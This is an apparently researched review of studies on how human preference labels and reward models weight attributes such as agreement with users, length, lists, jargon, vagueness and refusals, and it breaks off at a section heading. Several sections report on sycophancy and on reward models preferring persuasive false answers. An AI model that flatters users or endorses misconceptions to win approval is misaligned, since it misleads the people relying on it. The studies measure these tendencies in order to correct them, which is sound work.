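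No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a weight of 0.24. Small weights add up, so a response that leads on five features with weights of 0.2 each would win 73% of the time. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of the choices in a validation set of 1,000 pairs, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. A short list of named attributes can therefore predict these choices about as well as a large reward model, but the two may still weight the attributes differently.

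Raters tended to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs and responses that were truthful. GPT-4 had judged agreement with stated beliefs and with implied beliefs separately, but the regression would fit almost as well with a higher weight on one and a lower weight on the other. Sharma and colleagues therefore reported the combined effect, which the data determine more precisely. It remained among the strongest predictors when they left out a sixth of the data at a time or dropped one of the other features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger predictor.

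The weights are probably somewhat too small, because the analysis assumed in advance that most of them lie close to zero (a Laplace prior with a scale of 0.01). This pulls every estimate toward zero, by roughly 0.05 for a feature that differs in half of the 15,000 pairs, or about a fifth of the largest weight. Length was not a feature, but GPT-4 judged which response was more concise and which was more thorough, so any preference for length itself would appear in the weights on features like these.

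### When agreement is appropriate

Users are often right, so a positive weight on agreement is not necessarily a sign of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claims were valid and grade each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. They concluded that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

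However, ties also shrink such a gap, and they were the most common result in all three datasets. But a label weight depends only on the pairs that differ. The table approximates each attribute's weight when it is the only one in the regression, using the logarithm of the ratio of the two published shares.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Agrees when it should not | Pushes back when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
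| hh-rlhf | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.37 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.36 | 0.21 | −1.05 |
| Community Alignment | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.44 |

In hh-rlhf, the gap for inappropriate agreement was only 2.3 points, but its weight is almost as large as the weight on agreeableness in general. The gap is small mainly because both responses were judged the same way in 85% of pairs. When only one response agreed inappropriately, the crowdworkers favoured it by about the same odds as they favoured agreeable responses overall. These weights don't control for anything else, so the agreeing response may also have been better in other ways.

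The choice of grader also matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the grading with two other language models. When asked which response was more agreeable, or whether neither was, any two of the three graders gave the same answer for only 54% to 61% of response pairs. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the grader, the hh-rlhf weight falls from 0.35 to about 0.25, although that model graded only some of the pairs.

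### Learning the attributes from the data

A list of attributes written in advance can miss ones that nobody thought to include. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) introduced WIMHF, a method that learns the attributes from the dataset. They applied it to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The method would probably miss correctness anyway, because it uses numerical summaries of text that are unlikely to record whether an answer is right.

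WIMHF starts by converting each response in a pair, A and B, into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, and subtracting B's list from A's. A sparse autoencoder then turns the difference into 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it and negative if B does. This step doesn't use the raters' choices. It finds the differences that raters could react to, which Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences.

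Next, a language model looks at five pairs with large values for each feature and describes the feature in words. To check the description, another model reads 300 new pairs and marks which response in each pair fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the description if these marks correlate with the feature's values at a statistically significant level. About 20 of the 32 features pass in a typical dataset. With 300 pairs, a fairly weak correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average correlation was 0.33. A description may therefore capture only a small part of what its feature responds to.

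The last step brings in the choices, with a separate regression for each feature:

log-odds that the rater chose A = α + β × (feature) + γ × (A's lead in word count)

Here β is the label weight on the feature and γ is the label weight on length. Including word count stops a feature such as "gives specific details" from getting credit just because detailed responses are longer. The regression does not control for the other 31 features, so two features that often occur together can both get credit for the same preference. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by fitting all their features at once.

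Movva and colleagues used AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, to measure how well the features together predict choices. For comparison, they trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset.

| Dataset | AUC, WIMHF features | AUC, reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
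| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| hh-rlhf | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The low figure for hh-rlhf contrasts with the earlier study, in which GPT-4's features nearly matched a reward model. GPT-4 read the whole conversation, whereas WIMHF computes its features from the responses alone. Whether a refusal is a good answer depends on the request, and hh-rlhf mixes ordinary requests with attempts to provoke harm, though Sharma and colleagues used only the helpfulness part. When Movva and colleagues accounted for the prompt in a regression on the full embeddings, the AUC on hh-rlhf rose from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes only part of the gap. Their analysis does not identify most of what a reward model learns from hh-rlhf.

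The features overlap with the reasons that raters give. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive ones. This is only modest support for the weights, because the active features are the ways in which the two responses differ, and annotators will usually mention some difference whether or not it decided their choice.

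### Opposite weights in different datasets

The table shows some of the features WIMHF found and how much a response's win rate changes when it has each feature and its length stays the same.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
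| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so these features are not directly comparable across datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore drew up a common list of features and had a language model mark them in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Several weights changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in hh-rlhf. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of that tone.

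These groups of people don't necessarily have opposite priorities, because they were doing different things. Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own requests, and many of the refusals they rejected were correct refusals of toxic requests. The hh-rlhf crowdworkers who judged harm were asked to spot it, so a weight against harmful replies partly measures how well they did that. They might have voted differently on requests they wanted answered.

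Prompts can distort a weight too. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, so the annotators were probably rejecting digressions. A reward model that learned a general dislike of sustainability from these choices would match the label weight but misrepresent the annotators.

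The way developers generate responses also limits which weights a dataset can contain. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM used many chatbots, which differ in style, tone and readiness to refuse. Community Alignment used a single model that wrote four answers with deliberately different values, so its responses differ more in content, such as luxury versus budget travel tips. If every response in a dataset has the same tone, the dataset will have no label weight for tone, even if raters care a great deal about it.

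The weights in raters' choices affect what a reward model learns. Movva and colleagues trained one on Chatbot Arena data, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and trained the model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its accuracy on the benchmark's other categories changed by no more than the margin of error.

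A pooled weight can also hide differences between raters. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each weight varies between annotators. The weight on writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists averaged −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across annotators. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, against the general trend. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) similarly divide each user's weights inside a reward model into a shared part and an individual part. Pooled weights may not predict any one person's next choice well. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that in PRISM, weights from the first turn of conversations predicted later choices in only 54.8% of pairs.

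### Ratings and choices from the same people

All of these analyses used a language model or an autoencoder to measure the attributes. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues instead asked the raters, who both rated the responses and chose between them. The strength of the preference, on a scale from −3 to 3, had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Where annotators strongly preferred one response, the ratings differed by three or four points in 93.4% of cases. But when the helpfulness ratings were equal, annotators still consistently preferred one response in nearly half of the pairs.

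The correlation describes the annotators' consensus, not their individual preferences. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before training reward models, they also removed the 22% of pairs with an average preference near zero. Label weights from the remaining pairs will probably be larger than weights from all the individual choices, much as they are when developers keep only majority votes.

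A study of clinicians went further and asked which kinds of attribute best explain choices. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 comparisons of answers to clinical questions from more than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries. The answers came from 13 language models. Clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. For 5,168 comparisons with complete data, Elhassan and colleagues predicted the choice from three groups of attributes separately and then from all of them together. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

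pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the regression) / (log-likelihood of a coin toss)

A value of 0 means the regression does no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it predicts every choice with certainty. The last column of the table converts each value into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the regression gave to the answer the clinician chose.

| Attributes | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
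|---|---|---|
| Safety: accuracy, harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Behaviour: refusal, escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Surface: length, clarity, completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of them | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more than safety does. But the separate values add up to 1.14, compared with 0.731 for all the attributes together, so the groups mostly explain the same choices. Adding the remaining attributes to safety raises the figure by 0.18, and adding the remaining attributes to the surface group raises it by 0.14. "Surface" is a questionable name for a group that includes completeness, because an incomplete clinical answer can leave out a warning sign. Because the group combines length with clarity and completeness, the result gives no separate weight for length.

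Clinicians may have cared about refusals despite the near-zero figure for behaviour. Refusals and escalations were uncommon, and an attribute that rarely differs between two answers cannot explain many choices, however large its weight.

The clinicians' own scores also fit poorly with the study's title. The chosen answer had a lower harmlessness score than the rejected one in 4.0% of comparisons, an equal score in 42.0% and a higher score in 54.0%. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time. When the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time. The evidence that preference is a poor guide to safety comes more from comparing whole models. The model that clinicians preferred most had harmlessness failures in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, but the models did not all answer the same cases.

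Such close agreement between scores and choices could mean that clinicians based their choices on safety, or that they scored an answer as safer because they liked it. The MultiPref dataset offers some evidence. Four people judge each pair of responses, comparing them on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also making an overall choice. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs in which one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Raters chose the other response in only 0.6% of 2,707 cases when their own judgements of the criteria determined which response was better, but in 28.8% of cases when the average judgements of the other three raters did.

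The judgements of a single other rater gave almost the same result, so averaging did not cause the difference. Evidently, people either disagree a great deal about which response is more truthful or more helpful, or adjust their judgements of the criteria to fit their overall choice. Either way, a label weight based on someone else's view of the attributes, including a language model's, can differ greatly from one based on the rater's own.

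### How a few choices limit one rater's weights

Regression needs many choices and usually pools many people. Pan and colleagues instead asked which weights fit a few choices by one person. They described each rater by three weights, for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which add up to 1 and are each at least 0.01. Only choices between responses on which the criteria conflict are informative, and each one rules out some of the possible weights.

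Suppose a rater finds A much more helpful (+1), B much more truthful (−1) and the two equally harmless. If she chooses B, her weight on truthfulness must be larger than her weight on helpfulness. In another pair, A is much more helpful (+1), but B is only slightly more truthful (−0.5), and she chooses A. Her weight on helpfulness must then be more than half her weight on truthfulness. Together, the two choices show that she gives truthfulness between one and two times as much weight as helpfulness. If she later chose A in a pair just like the first one, no set of weights would fit all three choices.

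Pan and colleagues applied this to 80 MultiPref raters, using up to eight of each person's earliest conflicting pairs. They then predicted each person's later choices from the weights that remained possible, but only when all of those weights favoured the same response.

| Maximum choices per rater | Choices used in total | Raters whom no weights fit | Wrong predictions on later conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
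| 1 | 67 | 0 of 80 | 5 of 61 |
| 2 | 117 | 1 of 80 | 12 of 89 |
| 4 | 180 | 2 of 80 | 16 of 106 |
| 8 | 225 | 4 of 80 | 16 of 95 |

For 78 of the 80 raters, some set of weights fitted their choices when each rater was limited to four. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because 14 of the 78 gave no information about direction. They either saw no conflicting pairs or called them ties. Even with a limit of eight, raters made fewer than three choices on average, and so few choices are easy to fit. When the limit rose from four to eight, the number of raters whose choices no weights could fit rose from two to four.

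The predictions were wrong in 15.1% of later conflicts at the four-choice limit, compared with 0.7% of the pairs without a conflict. Being right in about 85% of these conflicts is far better than chance, so a few choices carry information about how a person makes trade-offs. This does not show that the raters have different priorities, because one set of weights shared by everyone might have predicted these choices equally well.

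Better evidence of different priorities comes from 23 conflicting pairs on which all four raters agreed which response was better on each criterion. In seven of them, the raters still made opposite overall choices. In four of the seven, raters who chose differently had given identical judgements on every criterion, including how much better one response was than the other. They must have weighed the criteria differently, cared about something not on the list, or made a mistake.

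### Comparing label weights with model weights

To measure amplification, a researcher has to estimate the weight in the raters' labels and the weight in the reward model's scores on the same responses. Label weights differ between datasets, so one from hh-rlhf would be the wrong baseline for a reward model's scores on Chatbot Arena. The response pairs should also be absent from the reward model's training data, so that memorised choices do not affect its scores.

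In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to compare people's judgments with a reward model's. Both judged pairs made up of a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception and a truthful answer that explained the error. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind the chatbot Claude 2 preferred the false answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These crowdworkers had not supplied the model's training labels, so the test shows whether people and the model make similar mistakes, but not whether the model reproduces its own raters' preferences.

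Both weights must also be estimated with the same attribute measures. In the earlier example of a rater who cares only about quality, the false weight on length was 0.17 with a fairly accurate quality rating and 0.37 with a noisier one. If a researcher estimated the label weight with the accurate rating and the model weight with the noisy one, a faithful model would seem to more than double the rater's apparent preference for length. Using the same rating for both keeps the error from looking like amplification, although both weights still contain it.

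Finally, the researcher can put the weights on a common scale by running the same regression on the raters' choices and on choices simulated from the reward model. Any prior that pulls weights towards zero, like the one in the sycophancy study, must be the same in both regressions. Movva and colleagues had the choices, the attribute measures and a reward model for each dataset, but they used the reward models mainly to gauge how predictable the choices were.

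Suppose this procedure gives label weights of 0.80 on correctness and 0.20 on length, and model weights of 1.20 and 0.60. Overconfidence alone would increase all the model's weights by the same factor. It could account for the 50% increase in the weight on correctness, but not for the full increase in the weight on length, which tripled and therefore doubled relative to correctness.

Some reward models, such as NVIDIA's weighted sums of ratings, do not produce scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. The researcher must first multiply their scores by the number that best fits them to the raters' choices. This removes any general overconfidence, so the comparison can then show only whether the model gives one attribute too much weight relative to the others.

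The difference between the two weights also needs a margin of error. To estimate it, the researcher can recalculate both weights on many random resamples of the data, drawing raters with all their pairs instead of single pairs, because one person's choices reflect the same tastes. In hh-rlhf, where a few people supplied most of the data, the margin could be wide despite the large number of pairs.

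## Rewriting responses to change one attribute at a time

To find out whether long responses score well because they are long, researchers lengthen a response, change as little else as they can, and score both versions with the reward model. If they also ask people to choose between the versions, they can compare its scores with people's choices. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it tends to change more than researchers ask it to.

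### Why one rewrite is not enough

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set out to measure an attribute's average treatment effect on the score:

effect = average of (score with the attribute − score of the same response without it)

A dataset contains only one of the two versions of a response that differ in one attribute, so the researchers had GPT-4o write the other. To vary length, they told it to make the response longer or shorter and change nothing else.

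GPT-4o changed more than the attribute it was asked to change. In one example, ArmoRM gave a score of 0.117 to an answer about the controls of first-person shooter games, written without capital letters. When GPT-4o lengthened the answer, it also added capitals and tidied the prose, and the score rose to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened this new version, the score fell only to 0.147. The two tidy versions scored nearly the same, so most of the original rise probably came from the tidying.

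RATE compares the two rewritten versions and ignores the score of the original. To see why this helps, split the score into T, which depends on the attribute, and B, which depends on whatever GPT-4o alters by accident. For a response that starts out long:

one rewrite: [T(long) + B(original)] − [T(short) + B(first rewrite)]

two rewrites: [T(long) + B(second rewrite)] − [T(short) + B(first rewrite)]

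Both lines contain T(long) − T(short), the effect of length. With one rewrite, the error is the difference in B between an untouched response and a tidied one, and it does not shrink as the dataset grows. With two rewrites, both responses are tidied, so the error averages to zero if GPT-4o makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions. If the original response is short, GPT-4o lengthens it and then shortens the result, and the researcher subtracts the shortened version's score from the lengthened version's score. The estimate is the average of these differences over all responses.

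Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers with ArmoRM's score at each stage. Averaged over the eight, the effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. If ArmoRM's scale factor β stayed near its starting value of 100, an effect of 0.019 would mean the longer version wins 87% of comparisons, and 0.002 would mean it wins 55%. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but they show how much the second rewrite can change the estimate.

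### Testing the method where the answer is known

Reber and colleagues checked the method using an attribute with no real effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review, beginning with "It", scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite began with "Great", corrected the spelling and scored −5.6. A second rewrite began with "It" again, kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore gives an estimated effect of −2 points for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives an estimate of zero. Over the whole set, the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero however many typos the researchers added. The estimate from one rewrite became increasingly negative, as did the naive estimate, which compares the average scores of reviews with and without the attribute.

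In a test of length, the researchers replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a review is positive, which should not depend on its length. They then selected reviews so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of length's effect rose as this correlation grew. Rewriting each review once gave an estimate near zero that drifted downwards, while rewriting it twice gave an estimate that stayed near zero.

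For real reward models, naive comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. They also examined a reward model from the company NCSOFT, whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including one towards length, from an earlier model. By RATE's estimate, the length bias shrank less than it first appeared to, and the changes may have introduced a penalty on complexity.

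### Errors that a second rewrite leaves in place

Reber and colleagues proved that their estimates are correct on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute.

Length can violate the first assumption, because GPT-4o may not remove everything it added. One of the eight answers lists the advantages of solid-state drives, and its first item originally named only their smaller size. After GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened the answer, that item still explained that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. If the final version is longer than the original, it is closer in length to the lengthened version, which is the one RATE compares it with. This could explain part of the fall from 0.019 to 0.002, so a small effect per rewrite may not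 mean a small effect per word.

The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model scores length more favorably in sloppy answers than in polished ones. RATE would then measure the effect of length in text polished by GPT-4o, while the people who rated the training data may have judged much rougher text.

Some attributes also make no sense for some responses. When told to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, GPT-4o produced a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to study AI judges, argues that accidental changes are acceptable only if their effect is small compared with that of the intended change. This is hard to achieve for length if its true effect is close to zero.

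Another safeguard is to test each explanation in both directions. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, had language models guess which behaviours made a reward model prefer one response to another. They then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. If the rewriter only polished the text, both scores would tend to rise, and the explanation would fail the second test. For one reward model, only 35.6% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both. After training on the results of such tests, the best explainer reached 48.4%. Plausible explanations of why a response scored well are therefore often wrong, or at least describe effects too weak to detect with imperfect rewrites.

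### Giving people and reward models the same pairs

RATE measures what a reward model responds to but not whether people respond in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measures both. The researchers studied five attributes that they regard as superficial: length, structure (mainly the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to have more of the attribute, and then rewrite that version to have less. They compared the two rewrites, as RATE does.

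The questions for length, structure and jargon came from users of Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language processing research, where being vague is clearly a flaw.

Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged four of the attributes, each rating at most three pairs. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, knowing what the study was testing. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained all of them on the Skywork collection.

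The study uses two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the attribute higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the majority of the human judges prefer different versions

The human judges' majority verdicts also have a skew. If a model and the judges each choose the longer version in half of the pairs, their skews are equal, but miscalibration could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how often they choose it in the same pairs.

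| Attribute | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 26–44% |
| Sycophancy | Lower than people's | Higher than the models' | 40.6% |
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% |

(The range for length follows from the other figures. Miscalibration cannot be smaller than the gap between the two skews, and the average over the five attributes is 39.4%.)

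The models differed from people most clearly on vagueness, jargon and length. They tended to prefer longer and vaguer versions, which people mostly rejected. They had almost no preference on jargon, while people chose the plainer version about four times out of five. They chose structured versions at the same overall rate as people, and sycophantic versions less often. The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found skew and miscalibration in them too, so these tendencies are not confined to models trained on Skywork.

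### How much disagreement to expect

People's verdicts on these pairs were too noisy for even an ideal model to reach zero miscalibration, the standard *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* sets. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, so three judges flipping coins would average 75%. The actual averages were 71.9% for length, 74.1% for sycophancy, 77.3% for jargon, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. Judges could also choose a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, so the scores near or below 75% do not prove that they were guessing.

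A second panel of people would therefore often contradict the first. If every length pair had the same 33.7% chance of producing a majority for the longer version, two panels would disagree on 2 × 0.337 × 0.663, or 45%, of the pairs. The models' miscalibration on length was no higher. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on more than 100,000 human comparisons of chatbots, also found that predictions of people's choices levelled off at 66% accuracy. Those comparisons followed whole conversations, so the figure is not an exact benchmark, but an average miscalibration of 39.4% is less alarming if even the best predictions are wrong about 34% of the time.

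Skew is more reliable because random errors on individual pairs partly cancel out. People chose the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, which is too few to be likely by chance. The 26-point gap between models and people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the difference on length is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Rewrites meant to change only a response's length may also change other attributes. In the study's sample pair, a plain sentence about exercise becomes a longer one that adds jargon ("muscular fortification") and new information (a recommendation of 30 minutes of activity a day). In the sample pair for vagueness, the specific answer is in prose and the vague one is a bulleted list. Since the reward models strongly favour lists, some of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for structure. In the pairs for structure,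 the published instruction for the second rewrite tells GPT-4o to remove agreeable language, not lists. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the pairs did not isolate structure.

### Did the models amplify their training labels?

The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from the models' training data and recorded how often each attribute appeared in chosen and rejected responses. Structured responses were chosen 65.5% of the time, and both structure and jargon correlated positively with being chosen. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having an attribute and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for one strong reward model. For length, the figures were −0.09 and +0.67. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* bases its conclusion about magnified skews on these figures.

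The correlations are hard to reconcile with the skews. If one response in each pair is longer, the correlation between being longer and being preferred is 2 × skew − 1. People's skew of 33.7% would give −0.33, not the reported −0.09. The models' skew of 60.1% would give +0.20, not +0.67, although the 60.1% is an average over four models and the +0.67 describes one. The two sets of figures must come from different calculations or different subsets of the data. Both show that the models favor longer responses more than people do, but by different amounts.

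A larger problem with using the human judges as a baseline is that they did not supply the training labels. The labels favoured responses that contained jargon, but the judges rejected those responses. A model that disagrees with the judges may therefore match its training labels better than they do.

The study also describes the chosen responses in the training data as human-chosen, although AI models supplied most of the Skywork labels. The study used the collection's second version. Liu and colleagues had removed about 5,000 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench from that version, but this barely changes the share of AI labels. They list the annotators of the safety pairs as human, but *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes the training part of that safety dataset as labelled by GPT-4. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the dataset, confirms that GPT-4 judged the harmfulness of at least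 some of the prompts. Only the HelpSteer2 pairs clearly reflect people's judgements of the responses.

ArmoRM labelled most of the Skywork pairs, so a weak link between length and the labels may come from ArmoRM's verbosity correction and doesn't show that people are indifferent to length.

Even a correct correlation between an attribute and the labels would not measure the weight the labels give that attribute. Skywork includes 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset designed to counter biases such as the preference for long answers. The rejected responses in OffsetBias look well-formed but contain specific errors. If long responses in the training data contain more errors, the labels could favour length among equally correct responses even though they show no overall correlation with length. A model that had learned the labels faithfully would then prefer the longer of two equally correct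 rewrites.

Two of the reward models had probably also learned from other data. *GRM Llama3 8B rewardmodel ft*, a Hugging Face page about a model from the same series, describes Skywork training that began from an earlier model in the series. The 3-billion-parameter model in the study probably also started from an earlier model, which its developers had trained on a mixture of about 700,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the annotations for that mixture. A preference for length could date from this earlier training.

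The evidence suggests that the models did not amplify people's preference for structure. The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, compared with 65.5% in the training data, but people also chose it in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. Lists probably decide more comparisons when little else differs. Counting wins also exaggerates a small preference, as the earlier example of a faithful model showed. If the 65.5% describes pairs that differ only in structure, the label weight is 0.64. A model with that weight would choose the structured version 89.5% of the time if its other score differences had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

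Counting wins cannot explain the results for length and jargon in the same way, because it pushes a model's skew further from 50% on the side that people already favour. If the models had shared the judges' dislike of long versions, they should have chosen them in about a third of the pairs or fewer, but they chose them in 60%. Neither noise nor the choice of measure easily explains this difference between the models and the judges. To show that the models amplified their training labels, the researchers would still need a comparable label weight on length from the Skywork pairs.

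### Training against the attributes

The researchers then tried to remove the models' preferences with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds rewritten examples to the training data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response showed a given attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the chosen response unchanged as the winner. They trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per attribute, adding ordinary Chatbot Arena examples for structure and jargon.

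The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
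| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

After the extra training, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement in miscalibration is clear only for vagueness and jargon, although the intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the results before and after training as if they came from different pairs. For length, the gap in skew shrank by more than half but miscalibration barely changed, as one would expect if people's verdicts on individual length pairs are mostly noise.

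Training one model against length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results. Its skew fell to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, while its RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%.

The method overcorrected on structure and sycophancy. The models had matched people's preference for structured answers, but the extra training lowered their skew to about 10 points below people's. They had already chosen sycophantic versions less often than people did, and the training widened that gap. The method can't avoid this, because the added attribute appears only in the losing response, whatever people think of it. The retrained models put less weight on structure because the researchers decided to treat lists as a bias, which conflicts with the preference of the people they asked.

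## Training experiments on where the weights come from

To find out whether a weight came from the labels, the base model or the training method, researchers train several reward models that differ in only one of these and compare the results. Such experiments show that reward models inherit some preferences from their base models, and that a preference for length is easy to reduce but hard to remove without changing something else.

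### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Using a method called exhaustive token search, they had each reward model score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The result therefore does not depend on which responses someone chose to collect.

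An earlier study used this method on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. To see whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They ranked words from a list that psychologists use to distinguish agency (pursuing one's own goals, as in "success" and "skills") from communion (relationships with others, as in "love" and "friends").

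Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so they reflect the meaning of the words and not just how familiar each word was to the model. The contrast is one of degree, because both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

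The language models already differ in this way before any preference training. To show this, Christian and colleagues compared the probability p that Gemma gives each token as an answer with the probability q that Llama gives it:

score of a token = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The difference in logarithms is, apart from its scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under the RLHF formula given earlier. Multiplying by the average probability gives scores near zero to tokens that neither model would ever use. Among about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

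### Holding the preference data fixed

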